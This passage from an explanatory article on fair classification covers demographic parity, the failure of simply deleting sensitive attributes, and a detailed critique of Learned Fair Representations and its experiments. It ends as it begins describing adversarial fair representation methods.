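# Fair classification by learned representations: demographic parity, Learned Fair Representations (LFR) and adversarial methods compared

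## Demographic parity, and why deleting the sensitive column does not secure it

Fair classification is the part of machine learning that deals with bias in automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. A classifier is a function, usually fitted to past cases, that takes a person's recorded features and returns a decision. It can favour men over women, or one race over another, even when sex and race are not among those features, because other features indicate them.

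Fair representation learning addresses this by replacing each person's record with a new description, called a representation, that should not reveal their group. Any classifier built on the representation should then satisfy demographic parity. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) proposed LFR, which describes each person by their closeness to a few prototypes. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) proposed training two neural networks against each other, one to produce the representation and the other to guess the group from it. Most later work follows this adversarial approach.

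X stands for a person's features and S for the sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age band, on which the decision should not depend. In most of this literature, S is either 0 or 1. Y is the true label, such as whether a borrower repaid, and Ŷ is the classifier's decision, with 1 as the favourable outcome. Z is the representation.

### The criterion and how to measure it

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, holds when Ŷ and S are statistically independent:

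$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1)$$

This is marginal independence, meaning that the comparison covers everyone in each group and does not first sort people by qualification or by true label. The usual measure of failure is the parity gap:

$$\text{parity gap} = \left|\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0)\,\right|$$

Suppose a bank approves 60 of 200 applicants from group 0 and 45 of 100 from group 1. Group 0 received more loans, but its approval rate is 30%, compared with 45% for group 1, a gap of 0.15. Approving 30 more applicants from group 0 would close the gap. Zemel et al. and Edwards and Storkey both report this gap and call it "discrimination".

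For a yes-or-no decision, equal rates and full independence are equivalent. When a model outputs a score, however, groups can have equal average scores without full independence. If everyone in group 0 scores 0.5, while half of group 1 scores 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the averages match, but a cutoff at 0.6 selects nobody from group 0 and half of group 1. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, call the weaker condition, equal averages, mean demographic parity. They argue that it is sometimes the better target, because full independence also constrains the spread and shape of the scores and can reduce accuracy when the averages are already equal. Someone who wants comparable average salary recommendations for men and women may not care about the tails of the distribution. But equal averages are not enough if a third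 party will later choose the cutoff.

The main rival to demographic parity is equalized odds, which compares people who share the same true label. It requires P(Ŷ=1 | S=0, Y=y) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=1, Y=y) for both values of y, so that false positive and false negative rates match across groups. If t is the shared true positive rate, f is the shared false positive rate and p is a group's base rate (the share of its members whose true label is positive), then the group's selection rate is tp + f(1−p) = f + p(t−f). The parity gap therefore equals the difference in base rates multiplied by |t−f|. With t = 0.8, f = 0.2 and base rates of 60% and 30%, the groups get selection rates of 56% and 38%. A classifier can meet both criteria only if the base rates are equal or t = f, and when t = f its decisions carry no information about Y.

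### Deleting S on data simple enough to check

Deleting the protected attribute S from the data does not always stop a decision from depending on it. Loukas and Chung (2023), in *Demographic Parity*, distinguish bias that comes directly from the attribute, which deletion removes, from bias that comes through another feature correlated with it, which deletion leaves in place. Such a feature is called a proxy. For example, a postcode can be a proxy for race, and a gap in employment can be a proxy for sex.

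Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) illustrate the problem with a small artificial dataset in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*. Each person has S equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden quantity v, which can be thought of as ability, is drawn from N(S,1), the normal distribution with mean S and variance 1. Two noisy readings of v, called u and w, are then drawn independently from N(v,1). The classifier receives u as a feature, while w is hidden from it and determines the true label Y, which is 1 if w is above 0.

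Suppose we delete S and keep only u, which is S plus two independent noise terms, each with variance 1. Given S, u therefore follows N(S,2). A rule that selects everyone with u above 0 selects 50% of group 0, where u is centred on 0. In group 1, u is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of √2, so the rule selects Φ(1/√2), or 76%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The parity gap is 26 percentage points, even though the rule never uses S.

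Moving the cutoff does not help. Group 1's distribution is group 0's shifted upward by one unit, so a larger share of group 1 clears any cutoff. Deleting u as well as S would not help either, because u is the classifier's only evidence about ability.

Putting S back as an input makes demographic parity possible. Since u − S follows N(0,2) in both groups, any rule that depends on u − S alone selects the two groups at identical rates. Zhang and colleagues found that a model can learn such a rule with adversarial training. An ordinary logistic regression given both u and S learned roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7S), where σ is the function that turns a score into a probability. The weights are equal because S is the best guess for v before seeing u, and u is an equally reliable estimate, so the best estimate of v averages the two. When they added an adversary trained to recover S from the prediction, the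 model instead learned roughly σ(0.6u − 0.6S + 0.6). The negative weight on S cancels the part of S that u carries.

With selection at a predicted probability above one half, these models and the plain rule give the following rates.

| Rule | Selects when | Group 0 | Group 1 | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, uses S | u + S > 0 | 50% | 92% | 42 points |
| S deleted | u > 0 | 50% | 76% | 26 points |
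| Debiased model, uses S | u − S > −1 | 76% | 76% | 0 |

Deleting S narrows the gap here from 42 points to 26, which is still well short of parity. The debiased rule reaches parity but requires S as an input, which is hard to reconcile with the view that fairness means ignoring group membership. Under this rule, a person with u = −0.5 succeeds as a member of group 0 and fails as a member of group 1.

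Deleting the sensitive column is even less effective on real data, because weak proxies add up. Suppose that within each group the features are independent and normally distributed, and that each feature's mean differs between the groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the groups are the same size, the best guess of S from one feature is right only 54% of the time, so an analyst looking through the columns for proxies might not flag any of them. With 100 such features, the best guess is right 84% of the time.

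### Where to intervene

Researchers classify the remedies by when they act. Pre-processing changes the data before training. Loukas and Chung, for instance, compute the distribution closest to the original data that makes Y independent of S while preserving how each relates to the other features. They then train ordinary classifiers on synthetic records drawn from it. An older pre-processing method, which Zemel and colleagues used as a comparison, relabels the most promising rejected members of the disadvantaged group as accepted until the two groups' acceptance rates match in the training data. In-processing changes the training, for example by adding a penalty for unequal predictions or, as Zhang and colleagues did, an adversary. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's decisions without changing the model. Lowering group 0's cutoff from 0 to −1 in the toy data would be post-processing,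 and it yields the same decisions as the debiased model.

Fair representations fit two of these categories. The encoder, the function that turns X into Z, is trained with a fairness term, which resembles in-processing. But its output is a dataset that recipients can treat as pre-processed data.

### Objections to parity, and what its defenders reply

The most common objection to demographic parity is that a perfect predictor can violate it. In the toy data, w has the same distribution as u, so the base rates are 50% and 76%, and a classifier that got every case right would have a parity gap of 26 points. Closing the gap requires accepting errors, and theorems give a lower bound on how many. Zemel and colleagues, whose own method aims at parity, acknowledge this objection with the example of university admissions. If members of one population are in fact more likely to succeed at university,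 equal admission rates ignore a real difference. They note that their framework could handle unequal quotas, but they would prefer a form of control that forces neither equality nor quotas.

A classifier can also satisfy parity and still treat people badly, because parity constrains how many members of each group are selected, not which ones. Zemel and colleagues describe an employer who interviews the right share of a protected group but deliberately picks its unqualified members, expecting them to fail. Poor selection can also satisfy parity without malice. In the toy data, selecting everyone whose u lies between 0 and 1 takes 26% of each group, which satisfies parity exactly without using S but rejects all the strongest candidates. Zemel and colleagues therefore pair parity with individual fairness, which requires a classifier to treat people alike if they are alike in the respects that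 matter for the task. The two aims can conflict. The two people with u = −0.5 have the same reading but get different decisions, and whether that is unfair depends on whether the reading means the same thing in both groups.

The case for parity rests largely on distrust of the recorded label, Y. Equalized odds and plain accuracy both treat Y as the truth. If past managers rated women's work too low, a classifier that reproduces those ratings with equal error rates for each sex also reproduces the managers' bias. Parity does not use Y, so biased labels cannot corrupt the standard itself, although they can still corrupt the choice of whom to select within each group. Loukas and Chung similarly argue that a model which generalises faithfully from real records will also replicate the discrimination in them. In their US pay records from 1981 to 2013, slightly under half of white men fell in the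 bands up to $20 an hour, compared with more than 90% of Hispanic women. Gaps of up to 30 percentage points remained in 2013.

Demographic parity is also easier to measure than error rates. Anyone with a list of decisions and group memberships can compute the parity gap, but computing error rates also requires true labels. A lender, for example, can observe repayment only for the people it lent to.

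Much of the disagreement about parity is over why base rates differ. If the recorded difference reflects biased measurement, or past exclusion that a decision-maker should not continue, then the perfect predictor in the first objection is predicting the wrong thing. If the difference is real and bears on the decision, parity discards relevant information and can hurt the people it selects, as when a lender approves borrowers who then default. A dataset of X, S and Y cannot show which explanation is right, because both are consistent with the same data. It therefore seems reasonable to treat parity as a choice someone makes about a particular decision, and to ask separately how well a given method achieves it.

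### Selection rates in law

US employment law also considers group selection rates but does not require them to be equal. Since Griggs v. Duke Power in 1971, courts have read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act as covering disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice screens out one group more than another. A plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the plaintiff can still win if the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Because this rule uses a ratio, it can disagree with the parity gap. Rates of 4% and 6% fail the rule with a gap of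 two points, while rates of 80% and 95% pass it with a gap of fifteen. The rule's legal status is now uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone. It added that even race-neutral steps amount to intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance, which would seem to cover an employer who imposed parity by race on a hiring model. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, as Law360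 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Disparate impact remains in the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still invoke it.

### The regulator and the vendor

A group-specific cutoff is often enough if the only goal is parity on a single decision. The argument for fair representations starts from a division of labour that Zemel and colleagues took from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and co-authors. An impartial data regulator knows S and prepares the data. One or more vendors then train classifiers on the data it releases, each for its own commercial purpose. The regulator does not have to inspect the vendors' models or trust their motives. Edwards and Storkey also cite this separation of responsibility for fair data from responsibility for good predictions as an advantage of their method.

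The toy data show why this could work. Suppose the regulator takes u and S for each person and releases only Z = u − S. With a threshold of 0 on Z, a vendor selects 50% of each group, and with a threshold of 1 it selects 24% of each. A vendor that wants to exclude group 1 cannot do so. If Z is independent of S, so is anything a vendor computes from Z, however elaborate the model. This also stops the malicious employer, because a vendor needs to know who belongs to a group to single out its unqualified members. Z may still be less informative about one group, so decisions about that group may contain more mistakes.

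The protection also depends on the vendor having only Z. A vendor that kept the original feature could recover S exactly by computing u − Z. In Zemel and colleagues' setup, the vendor may only map representations to outcomes, but a rule or contract would have to impose that limit on a bank or employer that collected the raw records itself.

Outside a toy example, nobody knows the distributions, and a subtraction as simple as u − S is not enough. The regulator has to learn an encoder from a finite sample, keep enough information for tasks it may not know about in advance, and check the result with whatever tests it has. The representation is then only approximately independent of S, and a vendor with a stronger model than the regulator's may find traces of S that the regulator missed.

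### The datasets

Experiments on these methods repeatedly use the same few public datasets. The figures for the first three datasets in the table come from Zemel and colleagues.

| Dataset | Size | Label to predict | Usual sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 people | Income above $50,000 a year | Sex |
| German credit | 1,000 bank customers | Good or bad credit | Age |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 patients | Any days in hospital in a given year | Age (over 65) |
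| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants, after the usual filtering | New arrest within two years | Race |

Adult comes from the US census. Almost every paper includes it, although later researchers have criticised it as a benchmark. Its label is a fact about earnings rather than someone's decision, so parity on Adult means predicting high income equally often for women and men. Heritage Health comes from a prize competition to forecast days in hospital, which Zemel and colleagues reduced to a yes-or-no question. The news organisation ProPublica assembled COMPAS from court records in Broward County, Florida, to examine a commercial risk score of the same name. The dataset's label records arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who offends, so it illustrates the defenders' worry about Y.

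Comparisons between methods are less reliable when the test set is small. German credit has only 1,000 people. If 200 of them form the test set, split evenly between two groups with selection rates near 70%, the measured difference between the groups' rates has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. A method with no true gap would often show one of several points, so a difference of that size between two methods is weak evidence that they really differ. With 5,000 test cases, about the number Edwards and Storkey held out from Adult, the standard error under the same assumptions is 1.3 points.

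## How Learned Fair Representations works, and its first results

A regulator who wants to release data without revealing S needs an encoder that also works on people outside the original sample. LFR learns such an encoder from examples. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) credits LFR with starting the field. LFR places a small number of prototypes among the data. Each prototype is a made-up person with the same features as the real people. LFR then replaces each person's record with a list of weights showing how close the person is to each prototype. Training moves the prototypes so that the two groups have the same average weight on each one, while the weights still describe people reasonably well and predict Y.

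### The framework behind LFR

Three of LFR's five authors, Zemel, Toniann Pitassi and Cynthia Dwork, had worked on the same problem two years earlier. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the idea of treating similar people similarly into a mathematical condition. They assume that someone, perhaps a regulator or a civil rights organisation, has supplied a metric d(x, x′), which measures from 0 to 1 how much two people differ for the task at hand. Their classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and it must satisfy

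$$D(M(x), M(x')) \le d(x, x')$$

for every pair of people, where D is the statistical distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, D is just the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It more or less forces the classifier to use randomness, because a classifier with fixed decisions would have to treat any two people less than 1 apart identically. The vendor states how costly each outcome would be for each person, and a linear program finds the cheapest probabilities that satisfy the condition.

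The condition does not by itself guarantee demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest parity gap it allows equals the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the average distance, measured by d, that members of one group would have to move for their group to match the other. If that distance is 0.05, no classifier that meets the condition can have a gap above five percentage points. If the groups are far apart under d, parity requires breaking the condition somewhere. Dwork and colleagues suggest relaxing it only for pairs from different groups, so that similar people within a group still get similar treatment.

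LFR keeps Dwork and colleagues' division between regulator and vendor and their probabilistic mapping, but it addresses two weaknesses they had acknowledged. They described justifying the metric as one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and LFR learns a restricted kind of distance from the data. They also left open how to extend the probabilities to people outside the linear program, whereas LFR's encoder is a formula that applies to anyone. However, LFR has no hard constraints. Training balances a penalty for departing from parity against other aims, and the method sets no limit in advance on how differently it may treat two similar people.

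### From a record to a list of weights

LFR has K prototypes, v₁ to v_K. If each record has 14 features, so does each prototype. The encoder measures the distance from a record x to every prototype and converts the distances into weights with a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive ones that sum to 1:

$$m_k(x) = \frac{\exp(-d(x, v_k))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(-d(x, v_j))}$$

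Closer prototypes get larger weights. The representation Z is the list of these weights, m₁(x) to m_K(x). This is a soft form of clustering, in which a person can belong partly to several clusters.

The distance here is something that LFR partly learns:

$$d(x, v_k) = \sum_i \alpha_i (x_i - v_{ki})^2$$

where αᵢ determines how much feature i counts. Consider a single feature with α = 1 and prototypes at 0 and 2. A person at 0.5 is at distance 0.25 from one prototype and 2.25 from the other, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

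A larger α makes the assignment sharper. In the same example, people at 0.9 and 1.1 have weights of 0.60 and 0.40 on the prototype at 0. If α were 25, their weights would be above 0.9999 and below 0.0001, so these rather similar people would have almost opposite representations. LFR therefore treats similar people similarly only to the extent that training happens to find moderate values of α.

### The loss

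Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms, with multipliers that the user chooses:

$$L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y$$

The parity term compares the average weights of the two groups. If m̄ₖ¹ is the average weight on prototype k among people with S = 1, and m̄ₖ⁰ is the average among people with S = 0, then

$$L_z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| \bar m_k^{1} - \bar m_k^{0} \right|$$

With two prototypes and group averages of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), for example, L_z is 0.6. It can never exceed 2.

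The reconstruction term measures how well one could recover the original records from the weights. The reconstruction of a record is the weighted average of the prototypes, and the penalty is the squared error:

$$L_x = \sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat x_n \rVert^2, \qquad \hat x_n = \sum_k m_k(x_n)\, v_k$$

The prediction term is the usual cross-entropy loss for classification. Each prototype has its own score wₖ between 0 and 1, which training also learns, and a person's score r is the weighted average of these:

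$$L_y = -\sum_n \left[ y_n \log r_n + (1-y_n)\log(1-r_n) \right], \qquad r_n = \sum_k m_k(x_n)\, w_k$$

For the person at 0.5 in the one-feature example, the reconstruction is 0.24, which gives a squared error of 0.07. If the prototypes' scores are 0.2 and 0.9, the person's score is 0.28. The prediction loss is 0.33 if the true label is 0 and 1.26 if it is 1.

The parity term alone would be easy to satisfy by putting all the prototypes in the same place. Everyone would then have a weight of 1/K on each prototype, and L_z would fall to zero because the representation would contain no information. The other two terms discourage this. LFR's performance therefore depends heavily on the multipliers, which are hard to interpret in the published formulas because L_x and L_y are sums over people while L_z compares averages. Suppose the training set has 20,000 people, and A_z is 10 and A_y is 0.1,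 the combination most favorable to parity that Zemel and colleagues tried. Reducing L_z from its maximum of 2 to zero would then lower the total loss only as much as reducing the prediction loss by 0.01 per person. Their code probably averaged over people, and anyone who implements LFR from the formulas should probably do the same.

Zemel and colleagues fit all the parameters jointly with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss and choose better steps. The loss is not convex, so different starting points can lead to different prototypes. The user also chooses the number of prototypes. Zemel and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 in supplementary experiments, and found that more prototypes improved accuracy but made the results less fair.

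### A separate distance for each group

In the full version of LFR, both groups share the prototypes and their scores, but each group has its own set of α values so that the encoder can emphasise different features in each. This is because the same feature can mean different things in different groups. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population where one group steers its most talented students towards engineering and the other towards finance. An employer who looks for economics graduates in both would select the wrong people from the first group, even with equal selection rates. Zemel and colleagues give a similar example, where economics grades predict success at university in one community and sporting excellence predicts it in another.

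The encoder therefore needs S for every new person, not only during training. It can also give two people with identical features different representations if they belong to different groups. If α is 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, a person at 0.5 in the one-feature example has weights of (0.88, 0.12) in the first group and (0.62, 0.38) in the second. LFR does not check whether the feature actually means something different in the two groups.

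On Adult, α differed most between the sexes for the feature recording whether a person had never married, which counted for more among women. Zemel and colleagues took this as a sign that LFR can adapt its distance to each group. That's plausible, but the difference might also have arisen in training simply because it helped balance the average weights.

### What equal average weights guarantee

The parity term concerns the representation, while demographic parity concerns decisions. Zemel and colleagues connect them with a short argument. Suppose that L_z is zero, so that m̄ₖ¹ = m̄ₖ⁰ for every k. Multiply both sides by wₖ and add up over the prototypes:

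$$\sum_k w_k \bar m_k^{1} = \sum_k w_k \bar m_k^{0}$$

A person's score is Σₖ wₖmₖ(x), so the left side is one group's average score and the right side is the other's. The two groups therefore have equal average scores. This holds for any values of wₖ, including new prototype scores that a vendor fits for a different task.

This argument extends to the case where L_z is small but not zero. Each person's weights sum to 1, so the differences between the groups' average weights sum to zero. If prototype scores lie between 0 and 1, the gap between the groups' average scores is therefore at most L_z/2.

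But equal average scores are only mean demographic parity, which doesn't guarantee equal selection rates when a decision uses a cut-off, as most do. A counterexample follows from LFR's definitions, though Zemel and colleagues do not report it. It has two prototypes, with scores of 0 and 1. Everyone in group A has weights (0.5, 0.5). In group B, half the people have weights almost exactly equal to (1, 0) and the other half to (0, 1).

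| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average weights | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Individual scores | All 0.5 | Half near 0, half near 1 |
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Selected with a cut-off of 0.6 | 0% | 50% |
| Selected with a cut-off of 0.4 | 100% | 50% |

The parity term is zero and the average scores match, but neither cut-off gives parity. The weights also don't protect against the malicious employer, because a vendor can tell anyone's group by checking whether their weights are equal.

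The gap can be even larger. Suppose that everyone in group A scores 0.5, while 98% of group B score 0.49 and the remaining 2% score 0.99. Both groups average 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.495 selects all of group A and only 2% of group B.

LFR can represent the two-prototype case. Suppose there is one feature, half of each group is at −1 and half at 1, and the prototypes are at the same two points. An α of 0 for group A gives everyone in it weights of (0.5, 0.5), and an α of 3 for group B gives its members weights above 0.99999 on their own prototype. Training would probably not produce such an extreme solution, because ignoring the feature in group A makes reconstruction worse. Milder versions seem much more likely, for example if the features predict Y less well in one group and that group's scores bunch around the middle. The parity term cannot correct this because it compares only averages.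 Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, classify LFR as a heuristic without provable guarantees of fairness or accuracy, which seems right for decisions with a cut-off.

### Drawing a prototype at random

There is a way to get the full guarantee. Instead of releasing the weights, the regulator could use them as probabilities, draw one prototype for each person, and release only which prototype came up. If J is the prototype drawn, then

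$$P(J = k \mid S = s) = E[\,m_k(X) \mid S = s\,]$$

The right side is the average weight on prototype k in group s. If these averages are equal across groups, J is independent of S, so any decision based on J alone satisfies demographic parity, even one that uses a cut-off. In the two-prototype example, half of each group draws the prototype with score 1, so a cut-off of 0.6 selects half of each group.

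Zemel and colleagues seem to have thought of the representation as a single randomly drawn prototype when they defined the model. They describe each person as stochastically assigned to a prototype, and their claim that the representation contains little information about S follows if the representation is that prototype. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto (2019) present LFR in the same way. In the experiments, however, Zemel and colleagues computed scores from the full list of weights, and in their transfer test they used the list itself as the representation, to which the information guarantee does not apply. Cerrato and colleagues prove a related result about neural encoders, that a deterministic one-to-one encoder keeps all the information about S that was in X, while a random encoder can remove it.

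Drawing prototypes has drawbacks. The result for everyone in group A of the example depends on a coin toss, and as Agarwal and Deshpande point out, randomised decisions can differ for the same person if one repeats the procedure. A single draw also gives the vendor much less information about a person than the weights do. With 10 prototypes there are only 10 possible records, so the vendor can rank people into at most 10 levels.

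The regulator must also draw only once per person and keep the result. If the vendor could request five independent draws, someone in group B would almost certainly get the same prototype all five times, while someone in group A would have a 1/16 chance of this. With groups of equal size, the vendor could guess a person's group correctly 97% of the time.

### The earlier methods LFR had to beat

Zemel and colleagues compared LFR with a plain logistic regression and two existing fairness methods. One is the relabelling method described earlier, which Kamiran and Calders (2012) call massaging in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. In their example of ten job applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women were hired, a gap of 40 percentage points. The method first trains a model to estimate each applicant's chance of being hired. It then changes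 the label of the rejected woman with the highest estimate (40%) to "hired" and the label of the hired man with the lowest estimate (69%) to "rejected". Three men and three women are now labelled "hired", and an ordinary classifier is trained on the edited data. Choosing borderline cases is meant to limit the loss of accuracy, and changing labels in pairs keeps the total number of hires at six.

The method's weakness is that balanced training labels do not ensure balanced predictions on new people. Zemel and colleagues used an earlier version, in which both the ranking of applicants and the final classifier used naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class. They describe only the promotions, so it is unclear whether their implementation also demoted anyone.

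The other remedy adds a penalty to logistic regression and leaves the data unchanged. The penalty is the mutual information between the prediction and S, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other and is zero when they are independent. A parameter η controls the penalty's strength. Unlike LFR, this method produces only a classifier for one task, not a representation that can be reused for others.

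Zemel and colleagues used the 2011 version of this method, which had a known problem. The penalty depends on the rate of positive predictions in each group, and the 2011 version approximated this rate by feeding the model a single average member of the group. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, who had designed that version, reported in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (2012) that the approximation had not worked well, and they replaced it with an average over the model's predictions for actual members. Their results for the improved version come from 16,281 records in Adult, with sex as S.

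| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, uses S | 85.1% | 18.9 |
| Regularized, η = 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 |
| Regularized, η = 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 |
| Regularized, η = 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 |
| Two naive Bayes models | 81.3% | 0.2 |

Even with the improved penalty, when the regularized model has a gap of one point, it is barely more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone. That baseline would be right about 76% of the time, because about 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the data had high incomes, and women made up a third of the records.

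The last row of the table is a method from Calders and Verwer (2010), *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*. It fits a separate naive Bayes model for each group, then adjusts how common the positive label is in each until the gap closes. Kamishima and colleagues object that this raises the scores of everyone in the disadvantaged group regardless of individual merit. Still, the method almost eliminated the gap while lowering accuracy by about four points. Zemel and colleagues cite the method but did not test it, so their comparison leaves out probably the strongest competitor on Adult.

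### The 2013 comparison

The experiments used the German credit (20 features), Adult (14) and Heritage Health (1,157) datasets. Zemel and colleagues chose each method's settings on a validation set and reported results on separate test data. For LFR, they fixed A_x at 0.01 and tried 30 combinations of A_y and A_z, with both ranging from 0.1 to 10 and A_z also set to 0. The relabelling method had four variants, depending on whether the groups shared a model in each phase. For the regularized regression, they tried five values of η between 0 and 3.

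Learning Fair Representations uses two rules to choose the model's settings. The first selects the version with the smallest parity gap on the validation set. The second selects the version with the largest difference between accuracy and gap, so a point of accuracy counts as much as a point of parity. The two rules can select different models. If one model has 80% accuracy and a gap of five points, and another has 75% accuracy and a gap of one point, the first rule selects the less accurate model and the second rule selects the more accurate one. A model that gives everyone the same decision has no gap, so the accuracy of a model chosen by the first rule also has to be checked.

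Zemel and colleagues present the main comparison only as bar charts. They write that LFR reached very low gaps on all three datasets under both selection rules while keeping fairly high accuracy. Relabelling did well on Adult but left much larger gaps on Heritage Health. The regularized regression limited the gap more reliably than relabelling but did not match LFR overall.

Zemel and colleagues describe "discrimination" as a difference in the proportion of positive classifications, but their formula averages ŷ, which they define earlier as a score between 0 and 1. Unless they rounded the scores first, the bars in their charts show the gap in average scores, which could be close to zero even when the gap after a cut-off is large. Their accuracy formula has the same ambiguity. Without rounding, a model that gives every positive case a score of 0.7 and every negative case a score of 0.3 would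 have an "accuracy" of 70%, even though a cut-off of 0.5 would classify every case correctly.

If the measure is the gap in average scores, LFR's parity term directly limits it to at most L_z/2, which makes LFR's small gaps less surprising. Zemel and colleagues found it "quite surprising" that LFR had the smallest gaps, because it penalises imbalance in the representation and not in the decisions. Under this measure, a low value on the test set mainly shows that the balance LFR achieved in training carried over to new people. That is a real achievement, particularly as relabelling failed to do the same on Heritage Health, but it is a weaker result than demographic parity.

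The comparison was also somewhat uneven. LFR had six times as many settings to choose from as the regularized regression, whose η went only up to 3. The improved 2012 version of that regression still had a gap of 14 points on Adult at η = 5, though the scale of η may differ between the versions. Two selected points per method also show little of the rest of the trade-off curve, and later tests that use LFR as a baseline are more informative about it. Overall, the 2013 results are decent evidence that LFR can produce similar average scores across groups without a severe loss of accuracy, but weaker evidence that it does so better than the alternatives of the time.

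### Individual fairness

To test whether the methods treated similar people similarly, Zemel and colleagues introduced a measure they call consistency. It compares each person's score with the average score of their q nearest neighbours in the original feature space:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \left| r_n - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j \in \text{neighbours}(n)} r_j \right|$$

(The printed version misplaces the division by q, apparently by mistake.) If a model accepts someone and three of their five nearest neighbours, that person contributes a disagreement of 0.4. A consistency of 1 means everyone's score matches the average of their neighbours' scores.

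LFR had the highest consistency on all three datasets, again according to bar charts. Zemel and colleagues think this is because the reconstruction term rewards preserving information about X. Another possible reason is that LFR's scores are averages over a few prototypes, so they may vary less than the other methods' scores.

Consistency tends to be high for any model that treats most people the same way. Accepting 5% of people at random gives an expected consistency of about 0.905, compared with 0.625 for accepting 25% at random, although neither procedure uses similarity. It is therefore better to compare models with similar acceptance rates. The measure also assumes that distance in the raw features is the right notion of similarity, an assumption that was considered the hardest problem in the original framework.

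Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *iFair*, describe LFR's reconstruction term as only a proxy for individual fairness. A representation can approximately recover each record without keeping similar people close together. Their method also uses prototypes, but it penalises changes in the distances between pairs of people, measured on the non-sensitive features, and drops parity between groups from the loss.

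### What remains of S, and the transfer test

Zemel and colleagues also looked at the representations directly. On the Adult test data, the average weight on any prototype differed between men and women by at most 0.0027, and they report similar results for the other datasets. They concluded that the representation had "essentially forgotten" S.

This is a strong result for a randomly drawn prototype. With 10 prototypes and a largest difference of 0.0027, someone who sees only the drawn prototype could guess a person's sex correctly at most 50.7% of the time if the groups are the same size. With 30 prototypes, the limit is 52.0%. A small difference sets no such limit for someone who sees the full list of weights. In the two-prototype example, the difference is exactly zero, but the weights reveal everyone's group. Zemel and colleagues also tried a linear predictor of S on the weights, but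 it can miss the same information. Later work used stronger probes.

Their final experiment tested whether a vendor could use the representation for a task the regulator had not planned for. They removed age from the Adult features and trained LFR as before, with sex as S and income as Y. They then used the resulting weights in a linear model to predict age, and compared it with a linear model that used the original features. Accuracy fell by less than 7%, and the parity gap fell by more than 97%.

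The drop in the gap is expected from the derivation, since equal average weights give equal average scores for any linear model, whatever its target. The accuracy result is more interesting because no term in the loss specifically rewarded keeping information about age, and the reconstruction term could not preserve it directly once age was no longer a feature. But it is hard to judge how good that accuracy is without knowing what always guessing the most common answer would achieve.

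The test weakens another criticism from Lahoti and colleagues, that LFR ties its representation to one classification task chosen in advance, because a representation trained to predict income was still useful for predicting age. Their criticism that LFR also commits to a single protected group still holds. A regulator who balanced the weights by sex would have no reason to expect balance by race, and would have to train another encoder to get it.

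## How adversarial methods hide the sensitive attribute

LFR's parity term compares only the groups' average weights, so it misses differences like the one in the two-prototype example. Adversarial methods replace this fixed comparison with a neural network, the adversary, which learns to predict S from the representation. Any difference that helps the adversary predict S, in the averages or elsewhere, adds to a penalty that the encoder is trained to reduce.

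### The four networks of ALFR

In ALFR, the method that Edwards and Storkey introduced, the encoder is a neural network that turns X into a list of numbers, Z. These numbers don't refer to prototypes and needn't sum to 1. Three other networks take Z as input. The decoder reconstructs X, the predictor estimates the probability that Y is 1, and the adversary estimates the probability that S is 1. A joint loss with three weights combines their results:

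$$L = \alpha C + \beta D + \gamma E$$

C is the average squared error of the reconstruction, and E is the predictor's cross-entropy loss. D measures how much the adversary can tell about S from Z:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\,S\log \mathrm{Adv}(Z) + (1-S)\log(1-\mathrm{Adv}(Z))\,\right]$$

D is the adversary's cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed, so it rises as the adversary improves. If the groups are the same size and the adversary answers 0.5 for everyone, D is −0.69. If the adversary is always right and nearly certain, D is close to 0.

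Let θ stand for the parameters of the encoder, decoder and predictor, and φ for those of the adversary. ALFR is then a minimax problem:

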